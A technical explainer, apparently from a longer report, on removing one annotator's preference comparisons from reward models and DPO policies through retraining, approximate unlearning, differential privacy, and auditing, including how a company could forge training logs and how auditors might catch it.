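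A deletion from slice 1 would switch off everything, so the developer also trains copies that take the slices in other orders. With four slices and the orders 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1, a deletion from slice 1 still leaves the last copy with its training on slices 2, 3 and 4. That model contains nothing from the deleted record, but it has also lost everyone else's contributions to slice 1, so it differs from a model retrained on all the remaining data.

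The design has little effect on ordinary performance. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 43.6 on a general-knowledge test after this kind of training and 43.3 after normal fine-tuning, though it did worse on truthfulness (43.0 against 46.3). The language models were trained on example responses, and the deletion experiments used image classifiers, so the full method is untested on preference data.

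Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, go as far as training one model per person. They fine-tune a copy of the starting model on each person's data, add up all the weight changes, and discard the copies. To delete someone's data, they retrain that person's copy and subtract its weight change from the total. This works because every copy started from the same weights and never saw the others' data. Subtracting logged updates from an ordinary run fails because later updates depend on earlier ones. The retraining has to reproduce the original copy exactly, so the developer needs the same hardware and software. The developer also needs the deleted person's data, which replay does not require.

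Deleting 500 people one after another this way takes about 500 short training jobs, compared with about 125,000 if the developer retrains on everyone remaining each time. However, simple merging badly reduces quality. With 200 people's models merged, performance on a test about fictional authors fell to that of the untuned model. Kuo and colleagues restore performance by giving each person a mask, which selects the weights to use when serving that person. This could work for personalised assistants, but ordinary chatbot users are not its annotators, so they would have no mask and would get the poor merged model.

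A split by vendor may be more practical. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), each data owner trains a separate module, called an expert, and the developer can leave any expert out when running the model. If the company had built its model this way, it could drop everything from vendor B without further training. *FlexOlmo* does this in pretraining, where the experts can share frozen layers. Morrison and colleagues found that freezing those layers in post-training made the experts much worse, so they let reinforcement learning change the shared layers and then averaged the resulting versions. Switching off an expert would therefore leave some of its influence in the averaged layers, so the developer would have to recompute the average without it and retrain the small router that chooses between experts.

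Their combined model scored 49.1 across seven kinds of task, against 47.8 for a model post-trained again on all the data together, so training modules separately does not necessarily produce a weaker model. But they divided the work by skill, such as mathematics and code, and used no comparisons. People's preferences about tone or length apply to every skill, so they would be harder to keep in one module.

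### Now, later or back to an earlier model

For a model trained in the usual way, one retraining run costs about the same whether it leaves out 200 comparisons or 2,000, which is a strong argument for collecting deletion requests and handling them together. Liu suggests that providers do this when they retrain their models anyway, perhaps once a year, and that lawmakers set the deadline.

Processing deletion requests in batches can expose people who saw no need to make one. In another of Cianfarani and Cohen's examples, Bob checks a model, finds that it does not repeat his personal information, and does not ask for deletion. The company then processes everybody else's requests and publishes the final model, which does repeat it. They also cite an experiment in which removing the records most exposed to membership inference made other records more exposed. The company should therefore test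 each new model for the people it had reassured about the old one. Many requests may also arrive together, for instance if vendor B's workers organise, and the next model could then lose most of its data on some topics.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint takes hours instead of weeks, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. But it removes the annotator's influence only if the checkpoint was saved before training used any of the 200 comparisons. For run 41, that means going back almost to the start of preference training. Rolling back also discards every later improvement.

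Waiting for the next model costs the company almost nothing, provided that it keeps the comparisons, RM-6 and the outputs of the affected policies out of that model's training. Waiting also has a privacy advantage. If the company published a version of run 45 that differed only by the deletion, anyone could compare it with the old one to see what changed. *TRACE* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that recovered 5% of the deleted texts word for word after exact retraining, and 51% after an approximate method. A new model differs from the old one in many other ways, which would probably make such attacks harder.

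| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain at once | A model reveals sensitive information, or an authority has ordered it | The full cost falls on a single request |
| Collect requests, then retrain | Requests are frequent, and a filter can cover the most urgent ones | People wait, and the old model stays in use |
| Roll back | The harm is urgent, and an earlier, unaffected model is good enough | Everyone else's later contributions go too |
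| Wait for the next model | Tests find no personal data in the current one, and its replacement is near | The current model keeps the annotator's influence until then |

The company can also combine these approaches. If run 41 turned out to repeat the question about the father, the company could put the earlier model back into service the same day, add the annotator's rows to the next batch, and bring run 41 back after retraining it.

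## Removing influence without full retraining

A company that needs to remove 200 comparisons out of 300,000 may want to avoid repeating the whole training run. Approximate unlearning instead edits the existing weights to make the model resemble one trained without the deleted records. This may take only a small fraction of the compute, but it is hard to know how close the result is to a retrained model when nobody has trained one.

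### Other work under the same name

Many papers combine "unlearning" with "preferences", but few of them remove comparisons from a model.

Some researchers use unlearning to align a model. Bad responses are cheaper to collect than good ones, because users report them and testers can provoke them. In *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to make bad responses less probable, without comparing them to preferred ones. When they unlearned random groups of 32 bad responses from Llama 2, some groups improved alignment and others made it worse. Their method, Unlearning to Align (U2A), therefore chooses which responses to unlearn and how strongly, based on how closely the gradient of the unlearning loss matches the direction of the gradient of the alignment score.

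Other papers borrow a preference loss to make a model forget a subject. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a 2024 method, takes the DPO loss and leaves out the preferred response. Up to a constant factor, its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h_\theta(y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the text the model should forget, such as an answer about a private person, and $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio from DPO. Minimising the loss makes $y$ less probable than it was under the reference model. If the company applied NPO to response B in the dementia example, the model would learn to avoid telling people to greet their father warmly. A model trained without the comparison would not have learned to avoid that.

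Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that suppressing an answer this way can also leave a trace. In a multiple-choice test, the suppressed answer may stand out because its probability is unnaturally low. Their alternative repeatedly samples several answers from the model, uses a preference model to pick one that differs from the original answer, and trains the model on it.

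Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use reinforcement learning to suppress particular subjects, such as the novelist Stephen King, in a model's responses. In the simplest version they tested, a program rewards any response that contains no name or title from a forbidden list. Across 20 subjects, the model's score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37, but its score on neighbouring subjects also fell, from 0.60 to 0.46. The method does not use the original training data, so a company could not use it to remove the influence of particular preference comparisons.

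| Purpose | Input | Success means |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning a model (U2A) | Bad responses | The model behaves better |
| Forgetting a subject (NPO) | Questions or texts about the subject | The model no longer gives the answers |
| Removing comparisons | The comparisons | The model resembles one trained without them |

### Why the policy is the wrong place to start

A preference comparison relates two responses, but run 45 trained the policy on neither of them, so lowering the probability of response B would not reverse any training update. The policy may have learned to give gentle advice from rollouts that share no sentence with B, and lowering B's probability would not remove what it learned from them.

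The company could instead calculate a DPO margin for the two responses and lower it, since the formula works for any policy and any pair of texts. But the margin in run 45 also reflects pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and other annotators' comparisons, and the company can't tell from it how much came from this annotator. The reward model RM-6 did train on the comparison, so the company can at least try to reverse the comparison's loss in that model.

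### Changing the reward model, then the policy

The most complete published attempt to do this appears to be the December 2025 work on explaining RLHF by Liu and colleagues. They begin with a bad response and look for the comparisons behind it:

1. Let the policy answer 500 prompts set aside from training, and use a published reward model to flag the bad responses. People judged a sample of 50 responses to set the threshold.
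2. Find the comparisons that best account for each bad response.
3. Train the reward model against those comparisons.
4. Tune the policy to the altered reward model on the prompts that went badly, and hold it close to its old behaviour on the others.

Step 2 relies on the structure of a typical reward model, whose last layer turns a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ into a score by taking a weighted sum. Each comparison has a feature difference, the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and training gives these differences high scores. Liu and colleagues try to write the bad response's features as a weighted average of such differences:

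$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \sum_i \omega_i\,\big[\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big], \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

The algorithm explains a bad response and its prompt as a weighted average of comparisons from the dataset. It adds comparisons, starting with the closest, until a weighted average of them matches the response. For example, two comparisons with margins of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 account for a score of 1.6. If no average of the whole dataset can match the response, the algorithm explains the nearest point that an average can match.

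In one example, a user asked what to wear to an interview at a coffee shop, and the model suggested soft leggings or high-rise jeans. The algorithm traced this to a comparison about comfortable, casual trousers for girls, where the annotator had preferred a response recommending leggings. The label looks reasonable for that question, but training the reward model on it led the policy to give a poor answer about the interview.

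This method traces influence more loosely than an influence function does, because it finds comparisons that resemble the response without estimating what would happen without them. It also matches the features of one response to the differences between the features of two, so adding the same constant to every response's features would leave all the differences unchanged but could change which comparisons the algorithm selects.

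For step 3, Liu and colleagues start from the trained reward model and reverse its training on the selected comparisons, making the annotators' choices less probable with each update. The update has no term to protect what the model learned from the remaining comparisons. That protection comes only in step 4:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad prompts}}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \bar\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other prompts}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

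Here $r_u$ is the altered reward model, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and $\bar\beta$ sets how closely the new policy must stay to $\pi_0$ on prompts that $\pi_0$ already handled well.

### Better responses, but no retrained model

Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue from HH-RLHF and on summaries of Reddit posts, with three models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They applied it after PPO and after ReMax, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. Between 24% and 29% of the validation responses were bad, and the method traced them to between 836 and 1,073 comparisons, a little over 2% of those used to train the reward model.

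The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's responses to those of the supervised fine-tuned model, on prompts not used in the unlearning.

| Model and task | PPO, before → after | ReMax, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, dialogue | 68.0% → 78.5% | 66.9% → 76.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | 67.5% → 76.5% | 66.8% → 80.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 70.4% → 79.2% | 71.2% → 80.4% |
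| Llama 2 7B, summaries | 68.4% → 72.5% | 67.9% → 78.1% |

A second judge agreed, but it was the same reward model that had flagged the bad responses, so GPT-4's verdict is the better evidence.

The penalty in step 4 was essential. Without it, the new policy beat the old one on 83–92% of the prompts that had gone badly, but on only 32–51% of all validation prompts. It had overfitted to about 130 prompts and become worse on most of the rest.

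The gains show that the whole procedure improves responses. They are weaker evidence that the selected comparisons caused the poor responses, because Liu and colleagues did not report a run that unlearned an equal number of random comparisons. The policy also received extra training on the prompts where it was weak, which might have helped by itself.

The bigger problem for a deletion request is that the method aims to remove only part of the selected comparisons' influence. Liu and colleagues rejected retraining without those comparisons, partly because of the cost and partly because it would remove their influence everywhere, including where it was useful. They designed their penalty to preserve the old behaviour on the other prompts, including whatever the comparisons contributed to it. If the company used this method for the annotator's 200 choices, the model would keep the annotator's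 influence on every prompt it already handled well.

The company could skip step 2, since the annotator's request already says which comparisons to remove. It could reverse RM-6 on them and then train a new policy from run 44's starting point, with the KL penalty measured from the original reference model. That would come closer to deletion, but it repeats the policy training, which takes the most compute.

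### Reversing a comparison in DPO

DPO looks more promising, because run 41 did train on the comparison and has a loss to reverse. For one comparison with margin $m$, ordinary training moves the weights in the direction $v$, the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability minus that of the rejected one's. Reversing the loss, known as gradient ascent, moves them the other way:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$$

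To first order, this changes the margin by:

$$\Delta m \approx \beta\, v^{\top}\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\|v\|^2$$

The change is always negative. When the margin reaches zero, the policy ranks the two responses exactly as the reference model did, but $\sigma(-m)$ is then 0.5, so the updates keep lowering the margin. They grow as the margin becomes more negative, because the reversed loss has no minimum. Since $v$ contains both responses, the policy also learns to favour A, the response the annotator rejected.

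Swapping the label is a milder way to push in the same direction. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, show that the gradients for a comparison and its swapped version always lie along the same line $v$, and only the coefficient differs. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the sizes of the two pushes towards A are:

| Current margin | Reversed loss | Swapped label |
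|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| −0.3 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| −3 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

With a swapped label the push fades once the policy prefers A, but it does not stop at zero either.

Gradient ascent quickly overshoots in the reward model with a single weight. Deleting one of the 70 comparisons that favour the longer response should lower the weight from 0.847 to 0.833. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent on that comparison's loss lowers the weight to 0.547, then 0.181, then −0.274. After a fourth step it is −0.842, and the model scores the shorter response higher by about the same margin it originally gave the longer one.

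Smaller steps help only if the company knows when to stop. The right stopping point is the margin that a model retrained without the deleted data would have, but the company is trying to avoid training that model. This margin is usually not zero, because other annotators' comparisons would have moved it anyway.

A common remedy, gradient difference, reverses the loss on the deleted records while continuing to train on the rest. In the example, the weight then converges, but to the wrong value. The remaining data has 69 comparisons in favour of length and 30 against, and the reversed comparison cancels one of the 69. The weight settles at ln(68/30) = 0.818, as if the company had deleted two comparisons instead of one. For a rare topic with three comparisons split two to one, reversing the loss on one of the majority cancels the other as well. Only the dissenting comparison still has any effect,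 so the weight falls without limit towards the opposite preference.

Real unlearning runs can do similar damage. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) used gradient difference to make a 1-billion-parameter model forget facts about invented authors. Afterward, the model gave the answers it was meant to forget 27% of the time instead of 78%, but its accuracy on real-world facts fell from 49% to under 1%. This test used question-answer pairs, and there seems to be no comparable test with DPO comparisons.

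### A Newton step, and when it comes with a proof

A better method would calculate how far to go. At the end of training, the gradients of all the comparisons add up to zero. If the company takes away comparison $z$, the remaining gradients add up to $-\nabla\ell_z$, and a Newton step estimates where they would balance again:

$$\phi' = \hat\phi + H_{-}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\phi)$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the reward model's trained weights, $\phi'$ is the edited weights, and $H_{-}$ is the sum of the remaining comparisons' curvatures. This update is nearly the influence function for deleting $z$, but it uses the curvature without $z$ and changes the model instead of only predicting the change.

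| Comparisons | Removed | Before | After one Newton step | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 30 | 1 of the 70 | 0.847 | 0.83287 | 0.83291 |
| 70,000 to 30,000 | 200 of the 70,000 | 0.847 | 0.844435 | 0.844437 |
| 2 to 1 | 1 of the 2 | 0.693 | −0.057 | 0 |

A single Newton step is very accurate when the deleted comparisons are a small part of the evidence. With three comparisons, it overshoots slightly into the opposite preference, but a second step brings the weight to within 0.0001 of zero. If the loss has a single lowest point, repeated steps, shortened where necessary, converge to the retrained weights.

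Certified removal turns this into a guarantee. It requires that, for any set of possible models $S$:

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{edited model} \in S]}{\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how well anyone could distinguish the model after deletion from one retrained without the deleted record, and many versions of this guarantee also allow a small probability of failure. Removing a record with a Newton step leaves a small error that might reveal the record, so the developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training to hide the error. The errors add up over successive deletions, and once they exceed what the random term can hide, the developer has to retrain.

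A reward model can meet these conditions if its developer freezes the underlying language model and trains only the final layer. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) shows that the loss is then convex and that each comparison's gradient is bounded. The paper is about privacy and does not discuss deletion, but a Newton step needs the same two properties. The step also needs the loss to have a single minimum, which sufficiently varied data or a small added penalty can ensure. The calculation is manageable because a final layer with 4,096 weights has a curvature matrix of about 17 million entries, which takes up 67 megabytes.

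The certificate would cover only that layer. If the frozen language model had already learned from the annotator's comparisons, it would retain their influence. Any policy trained on the old scores would retain it too. To extend the guarantee to a policy, the company would have to train a new one against the edited reward model, without the annotator's prompts.

Nobody has such a proof for a reward model whose weights all changed in training, or for a DPO policy. The loss has many local minima, so there is no single retrained model to match. A Newton step can also increase the loss where the curvature is negative. The full Hessian is too large to store, so practical methods use an approximation.

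Agarwal and colleagues' method, SIMU, keeps one curvature estimate per weight and limits the size of each step. Within the layers thought to store facts, it changes only the neurons that seem most involved in the material to be forgotten. After SIMU, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave 20% of the answers it was meant to forget, down from 85%, while its accuracy on the answers it was meant to keep fell from 86% to 78%. These test results cover one set of facts and don't establish a limit on how far the edited model is from a retrained one. Scholten and colleagues call methods without such a limit "empirical", to distinguish them from those with a statistical guarantee.

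### Limiting influence before anyone asks

Differential privacy limits every record's influence during training, before the developer knows who will ask for deletion. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ that differ in one record, and any set of results $O$:

$$\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(\mathcal{D}') \in O] + \delta$$

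The allowance $\delta$ is a very small probability that the limit fails. If $\mathcal{D}'$ is the dataset without the deleted comparison, the model is already about as likely to have come from training on $\mathcal{D}'$ as on the full dataset. The company could then meet the same kind of standard as certified removal without changing the weights, but it can't add this protection to run 41 after training.

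The usual method for training with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that calculates each comparison's gradient separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the average. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes itself as the first step towards applying differential privacy to alignment.

The developer also has to decide what to protect. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) notes that protecting whole records can be stricter than necessary when only part of each record is sensitive. Label privacy therefore protects only the annotator's choice and treats the prompt and both responses as public.

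That assumption fails for the question about the father with dementia. Cho and Sun make the same point with a prompt from a software engineer who has early-onset Parkinson's disease, and they protect the whole comparison. Label privacy also differs from deletion because it limits only how much the model would change if the annotator had chosen A instead of B. The prompt and the two responses can still affect the model without limit.

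### The cost in quality

Jiang and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy for DPO by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF. Accuracy is the share of test comparisons that the model ranks the same way as the annotator, and guessing would score 50%.

| Training method | What it protects | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Nothing | None | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD | The whole comparison | 16 | 55% |
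| Random label flips | The label | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | The label | 1 | 63.6% |
| PrivDPO | The label | 0.5 | 59.4% |

DP-SGD lost most of what DPO normally learns, even with an $\varepsilon$ of 16, a very weak guarantee that allows probabilities to differ by a factor of nearly nine million. It also took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues' own method, does much better because it adds noise only to the coefficient of $v$, the one direction in which swapping a label changes the gradient. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, it raises the coefficient $\sigma(-m)$ by 0.58 with probability 73% and otherwise lowers it by 1.58, which reverses the update. These changes average out to zero, so over many comparisons the policy still learns in the right direction.

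The guarantee holds for one pass over the data, and each further pass adds another $\varepsilon$. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone would also reveal the labels, so Jiang and colleagues fine-tune on both responses equally.

For RLHF, Cho and Sun add the noise only while training the reward model. A policy trained on the private scores, without using the comparisons again, has the same privacy guarantee. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon$ = 1 and a strong KL penalty, their policy fell short of the best possible one by 0.024. Private DPO fell short by 0.270, nearly five times the shortfall of the reference model with no preference training. With a weaker penalty, the two methods performed about equally. Cho and Sun also report better results than earlier private methods with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where they used the private reward model to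 pick the best of several responses instead of to train a policy.

### One annotator with 200 comparisons

These guarantees apply to one comparison at a time, but the annotator wants to remove 200. The limits add up, so a limit of 0.1 per comparison becomes 20 for the whole contribution. If the developer counted each of the 558 rows in prefs-7 separately, the total would be 55.8.

The table shows what this means for label privacy. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the annotator made one particular set of 200 choices and a 50% chance that the annotator made the opposite choice every time. The third column gives the highest probability that the trained model could lead the observer to assign to the correct set.

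| ε per comparison | ε for all 200 | Observer's 50% could become | True labels kept by random flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.01% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 73% | 50.1% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 52.5% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 20, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the model does not necessarily reveal the annotator's choices. To give the annotator a meaningful guarantee by flipping labels, the developer would have to make each label almost random.

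Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that with this approach and a fixed number of annotators, collecting more comparisons from each one increases the error in the reward model, because the extra noise outweighs the extra data. Their alternative averages the gradients of each annotator's comparisons, removes outliers, and adds noise to protect the person's contribution as a whole. In their theory, which assumes a reward model with fixed features, the error falls as each annotator contributes more.

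The number of annotators still limits what any such method can achieve. HH-RLHF had 115 annotators, so the average annotator supplied nearly 1% of the comparisons, and a method that offers that person a guarantee has to mask the effect of all their comparisons at once.

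## Checking that a deletion worked

Suppose the company has erased the annotator's rows, retrained run 41 and RM-6 without them, repeated runs 44 and 45, and told the annotator that the deletion is complete. That statement contains three separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The stored copies are gone | File hashes, searches by comparison ID, replies from recipients | A copy that nobody listed |
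| The company ran the procedure it described | Training logs, checkpoints, recomputation by an outsider | A forged log, or a different model in the product |
| The models behave as if they had never seen the comparisons | Tests against models trained without them | Influence that the tests do not measure |

The company can show that the rows are no longer in a particular file. The new prefs-7 is 558 rows shorter, and keyed hashes of the remaining rows show that they are unchanged. *Unlearning at Scale* creates a similar record for the file used for retraining, but warns that backups, caches and old checkpoints may hold other copies. No test can rule out a copy in a place nobody thought to search. The company can only list where it keeps data, search each place, and say when its backups expire.

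A hash is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it, because a company that controls both a file and its recorded hash can replace both. Giving the hash to an outsider when training starts prevents this.

### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot tell from the retrained weights whether the annotator's comparisons shaped them, because different datasets can yield the same weights.

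Their argument starts from the fact that each update uses only the average gradient of a batch. For a batch of $b$ records drawn at random:

$$\Pr\big[\|\bar g - \mu\| \ge \tau\big] \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the batch's average gradient, $\mu$ is the average gradient over all the data the records could come from, $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single record's gradient, and $\tau$ is a chosen distance. Making the batch ten times larger makes the bound ten times smaller. If the average gradients of two batches are both within $\tau$ of $\mu$, they are within $2\tau$ of each other, so when batches are large enough, one can nearly always replace another.

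This also undermines training logs as proof. Suppose the company hands over every checkpoint $\theta_t$ and the batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ that led to the next one. The auditor repeats each update and accepts the log if, every time:

$$\big\|\theta_{t+1} - \mathrm{step}(\theta_t, \mathcal{B}_t)\big\| \le \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ allows for rounding differences between computers. A dishonest company can keep its original checkpoints and, in the log, replace each batch that contained one of the annotator's rows with a different batch that gives almost the same update. The log passes the check, although the company never retrained the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Researchers designed such logs to expose people who steal a model and claim to have trained it. A thief has only the finished weights and must invent the whole training history, while the company has a real history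 and needs to alter only some steps.

Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches from the images that were supposed to remain after the deletion and kept the batch whose update came closest to the logged update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were about $10^{-6}$ away from the logged weights.

With preference data, a forgery can even be exact. If two annotators made the same choice about the same pair, their rows give identical gradients, so the company can replace one person's ID in the log with the other's. The log would then list the remaining row twice per pass. An auditor who checks that each row appears only once per pass would notice, but the mathematical test above doesn't check this.

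Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran, and that someone outside the company has to check that claim.

### Catching a forged log

In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) reply that known forgeries are usually easy to detect if the auditor sets the tolerance carefully. They measured how far apart two honest computations of the same update can be. The results below are for the digit network with batches of 100.

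| Where the auditor repeats the update | Ordinary settings | Deterministic settings |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of GPU | $10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Different type of GPU | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |

Forging entire batches produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format often used for language models.

Replacing a single record in a large batch was harder to detect. In bfloat16, with one record replaced in 100, the forged error was sometimes no larger than an honest one. The company's situation is similar. If run 41 used batches of 64, the annotator's 558 rows are scattered among about 4,700 batches, and most of the affected batches contain only one of those rows.

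Forging worked best on low-loss records, because their small gradients barely move the average. In preference data, those are comparisons the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Leaving them in also tends to change the model least, so an undetected forgery would more often hide a failure to delete a common preference than a rare one. But the largest network Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million weights, and nobody seems to have tried forging the log of a DPO run.

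An auditor with the original hardware, software and random seeds can require an error of exactly zero, which the replay system in *Unlearning at Scale* achieves. Without the original hardware, it is difficult to choose how much error to allow. An auditor who tested only one type of GPU and set the limit at $10^{-8}$ could reject a genuine log from another type.

### What the auditor still has to trust

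The auditor can check a random sample of batches instead of repeating the whole run. If the company forged every batch that contained any of the 558 rows, about 11% of the batches in the log would be false, and a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 91% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it as a forgery.

A better safeguard might be for the auditor to choose the random seed for the retraining run after the company has fixed its dataset. The seed determines the batches, so the company could not pick convenient ones and would have to do the training. Even then, the auditor has to trust the company on two points:

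- **The remaining data.** The company could have copied the annotator's comparisons into the new file under somebody else's pseudonym. Thudi and colleagues accept that proof of a computation is not enough without controls on where its data came from.
- **The model in use.** The company could retrain one model for the auditor and continue to serve the old one. The auditor needs to match the hash of the retrained weights to those running in the product.

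Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a company's computation. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it performed a calculation without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging batches. Few annotators could check such a proof or pay for an audit, so Thudi and colleagues suggest that a regulator might do it on their behalf.

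### Membership tests before and after

The company can test the models' behaviour by running membership inference on the deleted comparisons before and after the deletion and looking for a fall in the score. But these tests are inaccurate for comparisons, and they can be misleading about what an edited model has retained.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent to remove texts from a 6-billion-parameter model in response to 100 successive requests, then briefly retrained it on those texts. At the largest step size, the removal ruined the model. Its accuracy on the removed texts fell from 79% to zero, and retraining raised it to only 2%. But the AUC of a membership test based on the least probable words in each text fell from 0.71 to 0.26 and then rose to 0.75 after retraining, as if the model had recovered its memory of the texts.

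After a deletion, the test's AUC should match the AUC that the same test gives on a model trained without the removed texts. An AUC of 0.26 does not show that the removal worked, because reversing the test's answers would give an AUC of 0.74, which is high enough to often pick out the removed texts.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) found that removed texts remained highly detectable under a stricter audit. The researchers could also tell which texts had been removed by comparing the models from before and after the removal, and could reconstruct some of them accurately when they had access to the weights. An edited version of run 45 would carry the same risk because the old checkpoint is public.

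### Comparison with a retrained model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only that a model is indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one retrained without the deleted data. Failing to give an answer is not evidence of this, since a model that refuses every question also fails to give it. They examined four widely used benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Compares with a retrained model? | What a good score shows |
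|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Yes, though several later papers leave this out | Answers about invented authors have similar probabilities in both models |
| MUSE | For privacy leakage, but not for memorised text or facts | Depends on which of its scores improved |
| RWKU | No | The model resists many ways of asking for a fact |
| WMDP | No | The model does worse on questions about dangerous subjects |

All four test texts or facts, not comparisons.

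Even a comparison with a retrained model can make a successful deletion look like a failure. *Unlearning at Scale* ran TOFU's test on a model from which it had deleted 400 of 4,000 training examples by exact replay. The test compares two models' scores on the deleted examples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. The gap between the model and TOFU's official retrained reference was 0.21, with a p-value of about 0.00000004, so the exact deletion failed the test.

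The model after deletion was probably far from the reference because the reference came from a different training run. The model before deletion was almost equally far from the reference (0.2075), while the models before and after deletion differed from each other by only 0.015. The original training may also have taught the model little about those 400 examples, but the experiment did not measure this.

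For a fair comparison, the reference models must have the same starting model and settings as the model under test, and they must be trained with several random seeds to show how much retrained models differ. But a company that has trained such references for run 41 could release one of them instead. The comparison is more useful for testing an approximate method on a small model before relying on it for a large one.

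### Reward margins on the deleted pairs

The company can also check how RM-6 now scores the annotator's pairs. It may expect the new reward model to stop predicting the annotator's choices, but usually it should still predict them, because the remaining annotators agree. The reward model with a single weight for length shows what exact deletion does:

| Deleted comparisons | Probability of the annotator's choice, before | After exact deletion |
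|---|---|---|
| 1 of 70, with 30 against | 70.0% | 69.7% |
| 200 of 70,000, with 30,000 against | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| 1 of the 30 dissenting, with 70 against | 30.0% | 29.3% |
| 1 of 2, with 1 against | 66.7% | 50.0% |

A test that required the model to stop predicting the choice would reject the exact deletions in the first two rows. It would pass a model damaged by four steps of gradient ascent, which gives the choice in the first row a probability of 30%. The company should check how close the model's margin is to a retrained model's, which a low margin alone does not show.

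Testing only the deleted pairs can also miss their influence on other answers. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions to mathematics problems. After unlearning, it may fail on those problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. A model could also lose its preference on the question about the father with dementia and still give gentler advice about other illnesses because of the same label. To detect this, the company would have to compare the models on new prompts.

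Margins are even less informative about the policies from runs 44 and 45, which never trained on either response. The test also needs the deleted text, so the company has to run it before the final erasure. Afterwards, only an annotator who kept a copy of the text could repeat the test.

### Forgetting that further training reverses

An edited model can pass a test and then fail it after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues removed computer code and abstracts of scientific papers from the 6-billion-parameter model, then trained it briefly on no more data than they had removed. Each table cell gives accuracy on the removed texts, then on the retained ones.

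| Method | Original | After removal | After brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate steps | 78.9%, 65.5% | 9.1%, 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, steps six times larger | 78.9%, 65.5% | 0%, 0% | 2.1%, 1.8% |
| Editing selected weights | 78.9%, 65.5% | 27.8%, 51.4% | 31.5%, 53.5% |

In the first two rows, the brief training used the removed texts, so some recovery on those texts is unsurprising. But the model in the first row also recovered on the retained texts, which this training did not include, so it must still have held most of what it had appeared to lose. There was a sign of this in the internal activations before any further training, as they had moved nearly 12 times as far in the model that could not recover.

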